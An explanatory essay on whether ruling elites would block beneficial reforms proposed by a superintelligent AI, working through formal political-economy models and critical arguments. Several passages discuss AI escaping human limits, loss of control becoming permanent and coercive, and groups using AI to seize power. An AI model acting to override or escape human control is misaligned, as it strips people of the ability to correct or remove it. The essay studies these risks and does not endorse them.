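# Whether ruling elites would resist reforms proposed by a superintelligent AI

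## The claim, its terms, and the arguments over it

Political economists have long asked why governments keep policies that leave most of their citizens worse off. A newer version of the question is whether those in power would allow a change in law, taxation, technology or government that would benefit most people if an AI far better than any human adviser proposed it. Some people in the AI industry treat problems such as climate change as if solving them only required a clever enough answer. Their critics reply that good answers have been available for years, and that the people able to act on them have chosen not to.

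*Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (Friedman, 2026) imagines a conversation in 2035, after humanity has spent $15 trillion on a machine that seems able to solve any problem. Its makers ask for a roadmap to longer and more prosperous lives. The machine tells them to decarbonise the world economy immediately, at a cost of more than $6 trillion a year, and adds that they have had this roadmap since the early 2020s. To extend the story, suppose the government does nothing because coal regions will decide the next election. Or suppose the machine proposes replacing taxes on wages with a tax on the value of land. Most people would gain, because they work for a living and own little land, but the cabinet, whose members own a good deal of land, rejects the proposal.

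### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including policy analysis and persuasion. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Sparrow, 2023, *Friendly AI will still be our master*). People disagree about whether anyone can build one. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, can. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, and it need not be superintelligent.

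An elite is a small group with lasting power over collective decisions, whether through office, wealth, force or professional authority. Blocking means using power to stop a change that would raise total output or welfare. A land tax shows two of the reasons people block. A landlord who would only lose income to the tax is an economic loser. A landlord who sits in parliament because his tenants vote as he wishes, and who would have to sell the estate to pay the tax, is also a political loser, because the reform weakens his hold on power. Much of what such people defend is rent, meaning income or privilege they have only because of their position.

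Discussions of the subject often confuse three conflicts: rulers may refuse an AI's advice, groups such as unions and neighbours of data centres may oppose AI itself, and elites may use AI to strengthen their own position. A finance minister who shelves an AI's proposal for a land tax may still be eager to buy AI for the police, and a translators' union that campaigns against AI may have no view on land taxes. Voters' hostility to AI and a government's enthusiasm for it are therefore both poor evidence of whether the government would accept an AI's proposals for reform.

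### Advising and acting

How much a refusal matters depends on what the AI can do without permission. If it can only advise, its influence over a government depends entirely on the quality of its advice. A minister can block a reform by leaving the AI's memorandum unread, with almost no consequences for himself and without having to explain why.

Sparrow observes that writers on superintelligence take it as an article of faith that such a machine could thwart human attempts to limit its power. If they are right, elite resistance would fail against a machine that chose to use that power. Rulers could therefore block an AI's reforms only if the system could not override them or chose not to. The ethics of resistance also depend on whether the AI can act without consent. Resisting an adviser may deprive the public of a good policy, while resisting a machine that can impose its will may be the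 public's last protection from a bad one.

Many real arrangements would fall somewhere in between. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *On visions of a good future for humanity*, considers a loss of control that starts as partial and voluntary, then becomes permanent and coercive. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a case in which AI agents enforce the law while people keep control of the agents, which gives a company or an authoritarian government unprecedented legal power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns that such groups could seize control before superintelligence exists, using AI of intermediate ability.

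### The willpower argument

Friedman's complaint is that technology companies regard climate change as an information problem when it is "a willpower problem". Temple (2024) had already made the fuller case in *MIT Technology Review*, in an essay titled *Sorry, AI won't "fix" climate change*. He was answering Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had promised that AI would bring triumphs such as "fixing the climate". Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

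1. People already have the means to solve the problem. Temple's example is electricity, which nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries could clean up between them.
2. Societies do not use those means on the scale required. Fossil fuels still generated 60% of electricity in the United States when he wrote.
3. Interests stand in the way. Owners have put trillions of dollars into power plants, steel mills, jets and boilers that still work, and few will happily write them off. Every stricter law or new wind farm hits someone's wallet or blocks someone's view.
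4. More intelligence would produce better ideas and leave those interests as they were.
5. A superintelligence would therefore not solve the problem.

The first step is strong for electricity but weaker elsewhere, since Temple grants that it is still hard to fertilise crops or fly planes cleanly at a competitive cost. The third step covers far more people than an elite. A homeowner who fights a wind farm has no lasting power over collective decisions, and a family that keeps its old boiler until it breaks is not blocking anything. If Temple is right about the sources of friction, a good part of it would remain even under rulers with no interests of their own.

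Friedman cites Singapore's carbon tax, China's extension of its emissions trading system to steel, cement and aluminium, and Uruguay's almost entirely renewable grid. None of those governments needed a superintelligence, which supports him. But the same cases show that vested interests do not always win, and they leave open what made these reforms succeed and whether an AI adviser could provide it. He also argues that no intelligence can reverse certain tipping points once the planet passes them. This argument concerns physics and timing, and would hold even if every government were willing to act.

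The real weakness is in the word "solution". A solar panel is a solution in an engineer's sense. A policy that a legislature will pass, and that still works after the legislature has passed it, is a solution in a more demanding sense, and it is far from clear that people already know one for every country. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, tries to model the gap for the regulation of AI. Each simulated stakeholder in it maximises a weighted sum:

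U = α·(re-election) + β·(party) + γ·(economy) + δ·(national security) + ε·(AI safety)

In this simulation, stakeholders report a stance on each measure between −2 and +2 and the importance they attach to AI. A simulated government weights them by electoral power and returns a probability that it will adopt the measure. The weight on safety, ε, is usually not the largest. A licence for the most advanced models would add containment, but it does not pass. Voluntary commitments pass but add no enforcement. Only cheap, conspicuous measures, such as disclosure rules for deepfakes and a ban on scam robocalls, both pass and work. These results depend heavily on the weights, so they do not predict what an actual parliament would do. They do show that an analyst can search for what will pass as well as for what would work, and more intelligence might help with that search.

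### Replies to it

Most replies attack the fourth step. One is that a better adviser could find reforms with fewer losers. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many mutually beneficial trades never take place because nobody discovers them, transaction costs are too high, or a party will not share private information or cannot credibly commit to its side of the bargain. They expect advanced AI to help with all of these problems by providing a large workforce of AI brokers, monitoring that preserves privacy, and technology for enforcing agreements. In the coal case, that might mean a buy-out that satisfies plant owners, miners and taxpayers where human negotiators had given up.

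It is hard to promise compensation credibly to people who lose from a reform. If owners give up their plants today in return for payments over thirty years, a later government can stop paying. This is a commitment problem, because those who will hold power later cannot bind themselves now to compensate those who give it up. The problem is worse for people who would lose political power, because money does not readily replace office. Rulers also tend to block a beneficial change because it makes their own removal more likely, which economists call the political replacement effect. Even a well-designed package of subsidies would not obviously prevent this.

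A simpler reply appeals to cheaper technology. Temple accepts part of it, agreeing that better and cheaper alternatives make hard choices politically easier. If a new plant costs less to build and run than the old one costs to run, the owner may scrap the old one without any law. But Temple argues that no improvement in algorithms settles a dispute over where to build. One can add that invention does little where rent itself is at stake, since no technical advance will make a landowner indifferent to a tax on his land.

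A superintelligence would by definition be more persuasive than the best humans, so the fourth step holds only if even a superintelligence could not persuade rulers. Researchers have measured how far present systems can shift opinions, but a politician has to listen first, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that politicians will. They argue that decision-makers may be unfamiliar with the technology, distrust it, or expect to dislike its advice even when it is correct. Officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers in significant part for "personal acquaintance, loyalty, and ideological conformity". In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, an AI adviser might also serve a politician's narrow self-interest, in which case the minister could ask it how to defeat the land tax. Partly for this reason, they want developers to settle early what character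 such systems should have.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, goes after the interests themselves. His thought experiment supposes markets with almost no political constraint and technology with almost no limit, in which the firms that retain the most earnings outgrow the rest. For all firms together, retained earnings are

RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

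where F is production, w the wages of labour L, i the dividends and interest that households receive on capital K, δ depreciation, and g net taxes. Competition rewards firms for shrinking everything after the first minus sign. Wages fall to subsistence or to nothing, as many writers on automation would expect. But i falls towards zero too, because firms that pay nothing out to owners beat firms that do, and AI takes over from senior managers. The rich lose their place along with everyone else, and Pueyo finds hope in that, since it gives them a reason to stop obstructing reform.

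The argument is ingenious but rests on extreme assumptions. Shareholders who saw their dividends vanishing would presumably use their remaining power to change the rules in their own favour, without accepting reforms for everybody. The threat can change their behaviour only if they believe in it early enough.

### Whether elites would see it coming

One contributor to an online forum on AI goes much further, claiming that those who finance and regulate AI will never permit a superintelligence at all, because it would settle who started which wars and why, reveal details of genocides and open every closed file, and powerful people could not risk that. The writer concedes that this is speculation. Financiers would also have to foresee their exposure, give up the profits, and trust their rivals to do the same, and the massive capital investment that Friedman describes is evidence against this.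 It would be easier for them to own the system and control what it tells the public.

Others have doubted the competence of elites more than their motives. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Elites and AI*, collected stated opinions on whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI well. His own answer was "probably not". He warned that the quotations represented no particular group and were not strong evidence of anything, and they are best read as a record of disagreement. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected mainstream elites to try to slow AI down at the last minute, probably too late. The economist James Miller blamed incentives, arguing that two militaries might both see the danger of haste and still race because each gains by going faster, no matter what the other does. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme but did not explain why.

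The optimists in the collection also considered incentives. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, remarked that somebody would have benefited from a German atomic bomb, but nobody benefits if AI gets out of control and kills everyone. Jonah Sinick, a former charity analyst, believed that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational. Paul Christiano expected economic pressure to keep methods of controlling AI from lagging too far behind its abilities.

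Almost all of this concerns the danger from AI, which would kill rulers along with everyone else. A land tax would mostly benefit other people, while its cost would fall on the rulers deciding whether to adopt it. An elite could therefore handle the danger from AI sensibly and still block a land tax. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser's post is closer to the case of ordinary reforms. It reports that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, found the politicians he had met thoughtful and well-meaning, but that they seemed to him to spend 90% of their effort on hurting the other party.

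### Refusing for good reasons

A government may decline an AI's proposal because it cannot check the advice, rather than to protect itself. Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly even if it wanted to follow its instructions, so an error might come from how the question was put. *Superintelligence and Law* argues that people may be unable to find clear standards in judgments by AI agents that reason in languages no human can decipher, and that AI agents may write laws nobody can in practice obey. It also argues that rules that adapt in real time lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and so amount to arbitrary power. A land tax at a flat, published rate would meet these requirements, but one whose rate on each plot changed hourly, on grounds no owner could follow, would not, even if it raised output more.

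A government can sometimes check the AI's advice indirectly, by trying the land tax in a single district or by seeing how the AI performs on questions with known answers. It can do much less of this checking for advice about the climate in 2100.

Rulers might also resist an AI's reforms because they distrust the company that built it. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Goldman (2026) reported on a 13-page paper in which OpenAI proposed rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. Critics called its policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". People who see a company's own proposals that way are unlikely to trust proposals from its model. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, finds it suspicious that the people predicting superintelligence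 most loudly are the ones building it. He objects to leaving everyone's future to a small group of technologists. On this view, a minister who rejects the reforms may be trying to keep power from that group rather than to protect a ruling elite.

Even a government that trusts the AI and its maker may worry about its own successors. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models what happens when AI-run administrative procedures pass to a government with illiberal aims. As the procedures spread to more important domains and the criteria for reviewing them become more stable, the chance that the new government finds a way to abuse them while formally complying with them rises sharply. Governments in between may have good reasons to keep the procedures they inherit. This result comes from a model, though the paper includes testable predictions. It would still give a public-spirited cabinet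 some reason to reject a reform that works well today.

Disagreements over values are even harder to settle. Pueyo writes in sympathy with degrowth, whose supporters hold that production cannot grow indefinitely in physical terms and that indefinite growth in money terms is not always desirable. Proof that an AI's plan would double national income would not answer their objection. Similarly, an AI might forecast exactly how many pensioners a land tax would push out of their homes without settling whether the gain to younger workers justifies it. Someone must decide what the AI should count as a benefit, and people who disagree about that can refuse its advice in good faith.

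### The benevolent master

Sparrow's objection would stand even if all those worries disappeared. He takes his account of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected as they judge them. Domination requires only the capacity to interfere, so a slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave. Sparrow argues that, by the same reasoning, the pets of kind owners are still pets, and a friendly superintelligence with power over us would leave us unfree however well it behaved.

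Sparrow considers two ways to avoid this problem. First, the AI might act as an executive rather than a legislature and carry out what people decide after deliberation. But Pettit requires rulers to justify themselves in terms citizens accept, and citizens must be able to check them if they fail, in the last resort by overthrowing them. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence of the kind its theorists describe. Second, designers might build the AI so that it could never want to act against human interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and adds that a fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own.

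Price and Vold take nearly the opposite view in *Living with artificial intelligence*, arguing that safety seems to require giving machines moral authority along with general intelligence, and that this means a radical end to human exceptionalism. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a person can recognise an adviser's moral authority without giving it the power to enforce its views. Sparrow's argument has full force against a machine that rules but little against one that only advises, because his theory requires that people be able to say no.

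If a few landowners can veto a reform that most citizens want, and nobody can remove them, then by Pettit's test they dominate the other citizens. So although elites can cite Sparrow against handing power to a machine, they cannot cite him to defend their own veto.

### What evidence can test

Self-interested rulers can give any of these respectable reasons, so their motives are easier to judge from a pattern of refusals than from a single one. A minister who sincerely doubts that proposals can be checked should be warier of complex ones than simple ones, regardless of how much he stands to lose, and should become less wary after a successful trial. If he distrusts the AI's builder, he should accept the same plan from a source he trusts. If his objections grow with the amount of his own property at stake, his stated reason is probably not the real one.

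Several premises in the dispute can be checked against evidence now, without a superintelligence. Historians and economists can examine whether rulers have blocked beneficial reforms that threatened their position, and whether compensation changed their minds. Experimenters can measure whether officials change their views when they get good advice from people or existing AI. Claims about what a superintelligence could invent, and how well it could argue, are extrapolations from weaker systems. Data cannot settle whether benevolent rule is still domination, though whether people could still overrule the AI or the minister is a question of fact.

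## Formal models of rulers who block beneficial change

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) asked why some nineteenth-century monarchs kept out railways and factories when they could have let them in and taxed the proceeds. They argued that these monarchs expected prosperity to bring people who would remove them, and called this the political replacement effect. Their small mathematical model can be used to work out which rulers will refuse a beneficial change and how large the benefit must be for them to accept it. The published article of the same title (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006) keeps the same condition for accepting a change and gives more reasons to believe that change endangers rulers.

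None of this work is about AI, so applying it to an AI's proposals is an extrapolation. It is a fairly natural one, because "technology" in the model includes new courts, firmer property rights and the repeal of regulations that hold back production. An AI's plan for legal reform therefore counts as technology if it raises output. A land tax fits less well, because it also moves money from one group to another, and the citizens in the model are all alike.

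### How the model works

The country has one ruler, a mass of identical citizens and an endless supply of people who would like to rule. Each citizen produces A. A reform multiplies A by α, which is greater than 1, and costs nothing to introduce. Every round runs in the same order:

1. Output starts at its current level.
2. The ruler adopts the reform or blocks it.
3. Everyone learns what it would cost to replace him in this round.
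4. The citizens keep him or replace him.
5. A new ruler, if there is one, decides whether to adopt the reform.
6. Whoever is then in power sets the tax.

Citizens can hide part of what they produce, so no ruler can take more than a fixed share of output, and every ruler takes that share. A ruler's income therefore rises in proportion to A. A deposed ruler gets nothing from then on.

The cost of replacing the ruler depends partly on luck. It can be negative if he is so incompetent that keeping him costs more than changing the government. The average cost, which measures the ruler's incumbency advantage, is a share μ of output after a reform and γμ without one, where γ is at least 1. A higher γ means that reform erodes his advantage more. If γ is 3, a reform cuts it to a third of what it was. The actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of the average.

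One can find what the ruler does by working backwards. A new ruler always adopts the reform, because he has just taken power and wants a larger tax base. If the old ruler has already adopted it, the citizens enjoy the reform whether they keep him or not, so they remove him only when the cost of doing so is negative. He survives with probability ½ + μ. If he has blocked the reform, the citizens can get it only by replacing him, and they do so whenever the cost is smaller than the gain, α − 1. He then survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Office is worth α times as much after the reform, so the ruler adopts it when

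α·P[½ + μ] ≥ P[½ + γμ − (α − 1)]

Here P turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, because no probability can lie outside that range.

A planner who cared only about output would always adopt the reform and would replace rulers on the same terms as the citizens do. All the waste in the model therefore comes from the ruler's decision at step 2.

### Which rulers refuse

If γ is 3 and a reform would raise output by 10%, so that α is 1.1, the ruler's choice depends only on his incumbency advantage.

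| Incumbency advantage (μ) | Chance of survival if he adopts | That chance × 1.1 | Chance of survival if he blocks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.55 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The ruler with no advantage may lose power whether or not he adopts the reform. Citizens can easily replace him, and withholding the reform gives them another reason to do so. Adopting it raises his chance of survival from 40% to 50% and also increases his revenue.

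At μ = 0.5 the ruler cannot lose office either way, so he accepts the disruption and takes the extra 10%.

The ruler at μ = 0.2 blocks the reform because he is then certain to stay in power, whereas adopting it would mean a 30% risk of losing everything for 10% more revenue. With these values of α and γ, every ruler between about μ = 0.08 and μ = 0.41 also blocks it.

If the model is right, the governments that would most resist an AI's reforms are those that feel safe as long as nothing changes, whether they are dictatorships or democracies. One example might be the government of a party that has held power for decades under electoral rules that favour it, especially if the reform would bring new voters or new money into politics.

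All of this depends on γ. Acemoglu and Robinson state that if change did not make rulers easier to replace, rulers would never block it, since delivering higher incomes would make them both richer and more popular. The 2006 article gives three reasons why change might make them easier to replace. New technology may enrich a ruler's rivals, who spend the money on contesting power, as factory owners did. It may also move unrest to places he is not watching. A ruler with 100 battalions and two restless provinces can put 50 in each, but if trouble could start in any of ten provinces after a reform, he can put only ten in each. Finally, a ruler holds power because his abilities suit present conditions, and a challenger's abilities may suit the new conditions better.

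An AI's reforms could plausibly do any of these things, but γ would vary by proposal. A better treatment for malaria would presumably disturb a ruler less than an independent electoral commission would.

### How large a gain wins a ruler over

A larger α makes office more valuable and makes citizens angrier with a ruler who blocks. With γ at 3, these two effects together lead the ruler at μ = 0.2 to stop blocking once α reaches about 1.24. Even if γ were enormous, blocking could at most make his survival certain. His chance of surviving the reform is 0.7, and 0.7 × α exceeds 1 for any α above about 1.43, so he would not block a gain larger than that however severe the erosion.

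Both versions of the paper also include a simplified condition that hides this result. Under it, a ruler blocks when γ is greater than α + (3/2)(α − 1)/μ. This is valid only while neither probability has reached its limit. With α = 1.5, μ = 0.2 and γ = 10, the ruler blocks under the simplified condition, because 10 is greater than 5.25, but adopts under the full condition, because 1.05 is greater than 1.

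Dolfin, Knopoff and colleagues (2016), in *Escaping the trap of 'blocking'*, also found that rulers in the model block only when α is close to 1. For γ = 2, they report that no ruler blocks once α reaches 1.167. Solving the condition gives about 1.19, a difference too small to affect their conclusion. The same calculation gives 1.30 for γ = 3, and no ruler blocks for any γ once α reaches 2.

This is encouraging for anyone who expects very large gains from AI. A programme that raised output by half would pass, even though a modest improvement in tax administration might fail. The gain has to arrive quickly, though, because α is the growth within a single round. If a round lasted one four-year parliamentary term, a gain of 43% would mean growth of about 9% a year. If an AI delivered the same 43% over thirty years, each government would gain far less than it needs.

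The optimistic argument depends on the assumption that μ is never negative, which gives every ruler in the model at least an even chance of surviving the reform. That is why doubling output is always enough. A real ruler might expect much worse odds. If a dictator were certain to stay in power by refusing free elections, but had only a one-in-ten chance of staying if he allowed them, his income from office would have to grow tenfold before he would agree to them. Rulers who expect almost certain removal could therefore reject reforms that offer them nearly any gain, although large gains would win over rulers who face a moderate risk.

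### Rewards that do not grow

So far the ruler's only income has been taxes. Many rulers also receive a rent that stays the same size when the economy grows, such as feudal dues from peasants tied to the land. Acemoglu and Robinson call this rent R and allow it to include rewards other than money. A prime minister's rank would be an example, since it would not rise if national income doubled.

Suppose α is 1.5, γ is 4 and μ is 0.2. A ruler who lives on taxes compares 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 with 0.8, and adopts the reform. If the fixed rent is so large that taxes hardly matter to him, the reform no longer makes office more valuable, so α drops out of the left side. He then compares 0.7 with 0.8 and blocks the reform. The 50% growth matters to him only because refusing it might get him removed.

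In general, if μ is below one half, such a ruler adopts a reform only when α is at least 1 + (γ − 1)μ. Here that means a gain of 60%, and with γ at 10 it would mean 180%. The limit of 1.43 no longer applies, so a sufficiently disruptive change can fail however productive it is.

However, the ruler blocks this reform only if the rent is very large compared with his taxes. The threshold depends on his patience, measured by what he would pay today for an income of 1 in the next round. If he would pay 0.5, the rent must be more than about 3.4 times his current tax income. If he would pay 0.9, it must be more than about 17 times his current tax income. A patient ruler cares about future taxes, which grow by half every round as long as he stays in power, while the rent does not grow. These figures assume that a new reform of the same size is available in every round. With a single windfall, a smaller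 rent might be enough.

Education matters for a similar reason. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that skilled workers add more to the output of new industries than to feudal dues, so a better-educated workforce raises the ruler's tax revenue relative to his rent and makes blocking change less attractive. They add that rulers may refuse to educate people because educated people organise more easily.

The fixed rent also changes the long-run outcome. Without it, whether a ruler blocks reform does not depend on how rich the country is. If one ruler finds blocking worthwhile, so will every later ruler in the same position, and output grows only when a newcomer takes over. With the rent, taxes rise with each newcomer while the rent stays the same. The country may eventually become rich enough for even established rulers to accept reform, although Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this could take a very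 long time.

### When another country threatens

In an extension of the model, a ruler can also lose power to an invading rival state, and the chance of keeping it out rises with output. For a reform with α = 1.2 and a ruler with μ = 0.2 and γ = 3, the expected peacetime payoff is 0.84 from reforming and 0.90 from blocking, so he blocks. If the country would escape invasion with probability 0.8 with the reform and two thirds without it, the payoffs become 0.84 × 0.8, or about 0.67, from reforming and 0.90 × ⅔, or 0.60, from blocking, so he adopts the reform.

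Acemoglu and Robinson use this effect of foreign threats to interpret Russia's turn to railways after it lost the Crimean War. The effect is limited, because a reform that raises output by a factor α can raise the chance of repelling an invader by at most the same factor. A foreign threat can therefore change a ruler's decision only if he was already close to accepting the reform. For the ruler who refused a gain of 10%, the threat would raise the value of reform from 0.77 to at most 0.77 × 1.1, or about 0.85. This is still below the value of 1 he gets by refusing, so he would still refuse.

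On this reasoning, a government that feared a rival's AI might accept reforms it would otherwise block. It would still be selective, because better missiles deter an invader more than better primary schools do. The extension leaves this out by assuming that all output contributes to defence.

### Why citizens cannot buy the ruler's consent

If a reform makes a country richer, the citizens could apparently give the ruler part of the gain and still come out ahead. This reasoning draws on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds power to begin with. Acemoglu's "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" (2003) attributes the frequent failure of such bargains in politics to the commitment problem. No court can make those who control the state keep their promises, as it could with two firms that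 had signed a contract.

The ruler at μ = 0.2 refuses a gain of 10% because the citizens cannot bind themselves to keep him after the reform. If they could, he would compare 1.1 with 1 and accept. But in three rounds out of ten they will find that they are better off without him, and they will be free to break their promise. They could offer him a pension instead, but it would have to be worth about 70% of what the office would bring him, and his successor would have to keep paying it after he had lost all power. Paying him in advance would not help either, since he could take the money and still block the reform.

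*The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory experiment on this problem. Groups did better the more their players could commit themselves, even when they had to redistribute political power to use a commitment. The result supports the mechanism, though players who give up power in a laboratory lose much less than rulers do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for technology that can enforce agreements. Such technology would address the commitment problem directly, provided the next government could not switch it off.

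### Losing income and losing power

An older explanation is that the economic losers from a change block it. The economist Simon Kuznets discussed this idea in the 1960s, and the historian Joel Mokyr developed it at length. Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull later modeled it formally, as did Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott. In Krusell and Ríos-Rull's model, people skilled in an old technology vote to keep a new one out. In Parente and Prescott's, groups of workers or other suppliers use their monopoly over how an industry operates to protect inefficient practices. In both models, the people who block change are protecting their income and need not hold office.

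Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, made two objections to the idea that economic losers block change. First, they found few cases in which economic losers had stopped a major change. The Luddites, skilled weavers who attacked the machines that replaced them, failed. Second, Acemoglu and Robinson asked why a group with enough power to block a technology would not allow it and tax it.

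Their model has a monopolist who controls the government and a rival with a better machine. Suppose the rival's machine is four times as productive, and customers buy 2% less for every 1% rise in price. The monopolist earns a profit of 0.25 if he keeps the rival out. If he lets the rival in and sets the tax that raises the most money, he collects 0.5. He therefore gives up his own business and taxes the rival's, as long as he is sure of staying in power.

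Now suppose that he also collects 1 from the citizens while he is in power. He keeps power with probability 0.9 if he blocks the machine and 0.4 if he lets it in. If he lets it in, he loses 0.5 in expected payments from citizens and the profit of 0.25, but gains an expected 0.2 from taxing the rival. He will therefore pay up to 0.55 to keep the machine out. The machine's productivity and his lost profit are the same as before, so the whole change comes from the danger to his power.

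Acemoglu and Robinson point out that Britain's landed aristocracy kept its political power and supported industrialisation, even though industrialisation reduced the value of land. This is hard to explain if rulers block change only because they would lose income.

The argument is less convincing for a reform such as a land tax. It implies that a cabinet of landowners who felt secure would accept the tax and then vote themselves compensation out of the proceeds. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that limits on taxation might prevent such transfers. Politics also limits them, because many voters would notice a new annual payment to cabinet members, while few notice a privilege that has always existed. A landowner who could not openly recover what the tax cost him might block it purely to protect his income.

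The two explanations also predict resistance from different people. If lost income drives resistance, the opponents of an AI's reform might include translators, notaries and tax advisers, and compensation could win their consent. If lost power drives it, these people would complain but mostly fail, and effective obstruction would come from officials who stood to lose power but not their salaries.

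### When a majority does not know it would gain

*Resistance to Reform* (Raquel Fernández and Dani Rodrik, 1991) shows that a reform can fail even when rational voters decide everything and no ruler has anything to fear from it. The result requires only that some people cannot tell in advance whether they will gain.

Suppose a country has 100 voters and an AI proposes to open a protected industry to competition. The 45 voters who work elsewhere will each gain $1,000, and they know it. Of the 55 who work in the industry, 15 will find better jobs and gain $1,000 each, while the other 40 will lose $1,000 each. Everyone knows these totals, but nobody in the industry knows whether they will gain or lose. The reform would benefit 60 of the 100 voters and leave the country $20,000 better off.

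Each worker in the industry has a 15 in 55 chance of winning and a 40 in 55 chance of losing, for an expected loss of about $455. All 55 vote against, and the reform fails by 55 votes to 45. If a government had imposed it without a vote, the winners would have discovered who they were, and a later vote to repeal it would have failed by 60 to 40. So voters can reject a policy that they would have voted to keep once they had it. The reverse happens less easily, because a reform that passes and then disappoints a majority can be repealed, which is why Fernández and Rodrik call the result a bias towards the status quo.

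Greater intelligence could reduce this form of resistance. If an AI could credibly tell each worker what would happen to him, the 15 future winners would change sides and the reform would pass. The ruler at μ = 0.2 already understands his prospects and refuses because of them, so no forecast would change his decision.

Better forecasts can also lead voters to reject a beneficial reform. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 40 will gain $2,000 each and 60 will lose $500 each, but nobody knows which group they are in. Each voter expects to gain $500, so everyone votes in favour. If an AI published each voter's outcome in advance, the 60 losers would vote the reform down, and the country would forgo a net gain of $50,000. Compensation could persuade the losers to support it, if they trusted the government to pay.

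### Whether everyone knows what the reform is worth

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler and citizens know α exactly, but they might know much less about the effects of an AI's proposal. Earlier work gives a government several honest reasons to doubt an AI's advice, and in the model doubt has the same effect as a smaller gain. Suppose an AI promises a 40% rise in output, with μ = 0.2 and γ = 3. If the ruler and citizens believe the promise, the ruler compares 0.98 with 0.70 and adopts the reform. If they think the reform is equally likely to deliver the full 40% or nothing, the expected gain is 20%, and the ruler compares 0.84 with 0.90 and blocks it.

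The ruler's choice also depends on who knows about the proposal. Suppose the AI reports its 40% plan only to the ruler, who believes it. Citizens will not punish him for withholding a plan they have never heard of, so he is certain to survive if he keeps quiet. His expected payoff is 0.98 from adopting the plan and 1.00 from withholding it, so he withholds it. If the AI had published the plan, his chance of surviving a refusal would have been only 70%, and he would have adopted it. Acemoglu and Robinson did not consider secret proposals, but this case needs only a small change to their condition. If it is right, an AI adviser's influence would depend partly on who was entitled to read its advice, because some rulers would block a confidential recommendation but accept the same one made in public.

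### Whether citizens can remove the ruler

Publishing the plan helps only if citizens can do something about a refusal. In the model, they can replace the ruler whenever they would gain more than they lose by doing so, and Acemoglu and Robinson intend this to cover revolutions and coups as well as elections. They admit that nobody had yet built a model that included both insurrection and competition between parties. This simplification is serious because elections are scheduled, unlike coups, and a ruler who fears his generals will worry about different reforms from one who fears voters.

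In the model, every new ruler adopts the reform at once, so citizens who remove a ruler for blocking it always get the reform. Real challengers often depend on the same donors, landlords or officers as the ruler they replace. If citizens expected the next ruler to block the reform too, they would have no reason to punish the current one for doing so, and insecure rulers would no longer be under pressure to adopt it.

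*Replacement and Reputation* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that insecure rulers will behave well. In its model, voters can replace politicians, some of whom want to do a good job for its own sake while others need an incentive. Where voters can provide good incentives, one possible outcome is that incumbents work hard forever. Another is that voters expect a successful incumbent to rely on his record and stop trying, so they dismiss him, and turnover continues indefinitely. Which outcome a country gets depends on shared expectations. A ruler who expected voters to dismiss him after a success would gain little by adopting an AI's reform. Voters are sure of a good long-run result only where incentives work badly, because there they eventually weed out the politicians who need incentives.

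At the other extreme, a ruler whom nobody can remove adopts every reform, because he will still be in power to tax the gains. This assumes that his income comes from his citizens' work. If it came from machines or oil instead, he would lose this reason to want productive citizens, and the model would no longer show that a secure ruler adopts reforms.

### Whether the models can explain anything at all

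*Leave it to losers*, a blog post on Acemoglu's work with Robinson and others, criticises the models because they "appear to point in every direction at once". In the models, elites allow change if they are very secure or very insecure, and block it if they are in between. Someone who chooses the level of security, μ, after seeing whether a country industrialised can therefore make the models fit any country.

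The 2002 paper gives some support to this complaint. Historians have often blamed the stagnation of China and the Ottoman Empire on elites who were too secure, but the model implies the opposite. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that those rulers were less secure than they looked. Many Ottoman sultans were deposed or beheaded, and when Selim III tried to reform the army and state finances, the judges, soldiers and landholders threatened by his reforms removed him in 1807. Acemoglu and Robinson may be right about the sultans, but they reclassified them after noticing that the case did not fit the model. The published article omits this discussion and describes its remaining historical interpretations as "necessarily speculative".

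The objection does not apply to two of the model's claims. For a given ruler and a given γ, a larger publicly known gain never makes blocking more likely, and a ruler should never resist a change that does not weaken him. Someone who measured a ruler's security before the ruler decided could prove either claim wrong. Dolfin and colleagues report that two of them tested the link between political competition and innovation on 102 countries between 1980 and 2005, and that the results supported the model. The simulation by Dolfin and colleagues is weaker support, because they assume that more powerful rulers are more willing to innovate.

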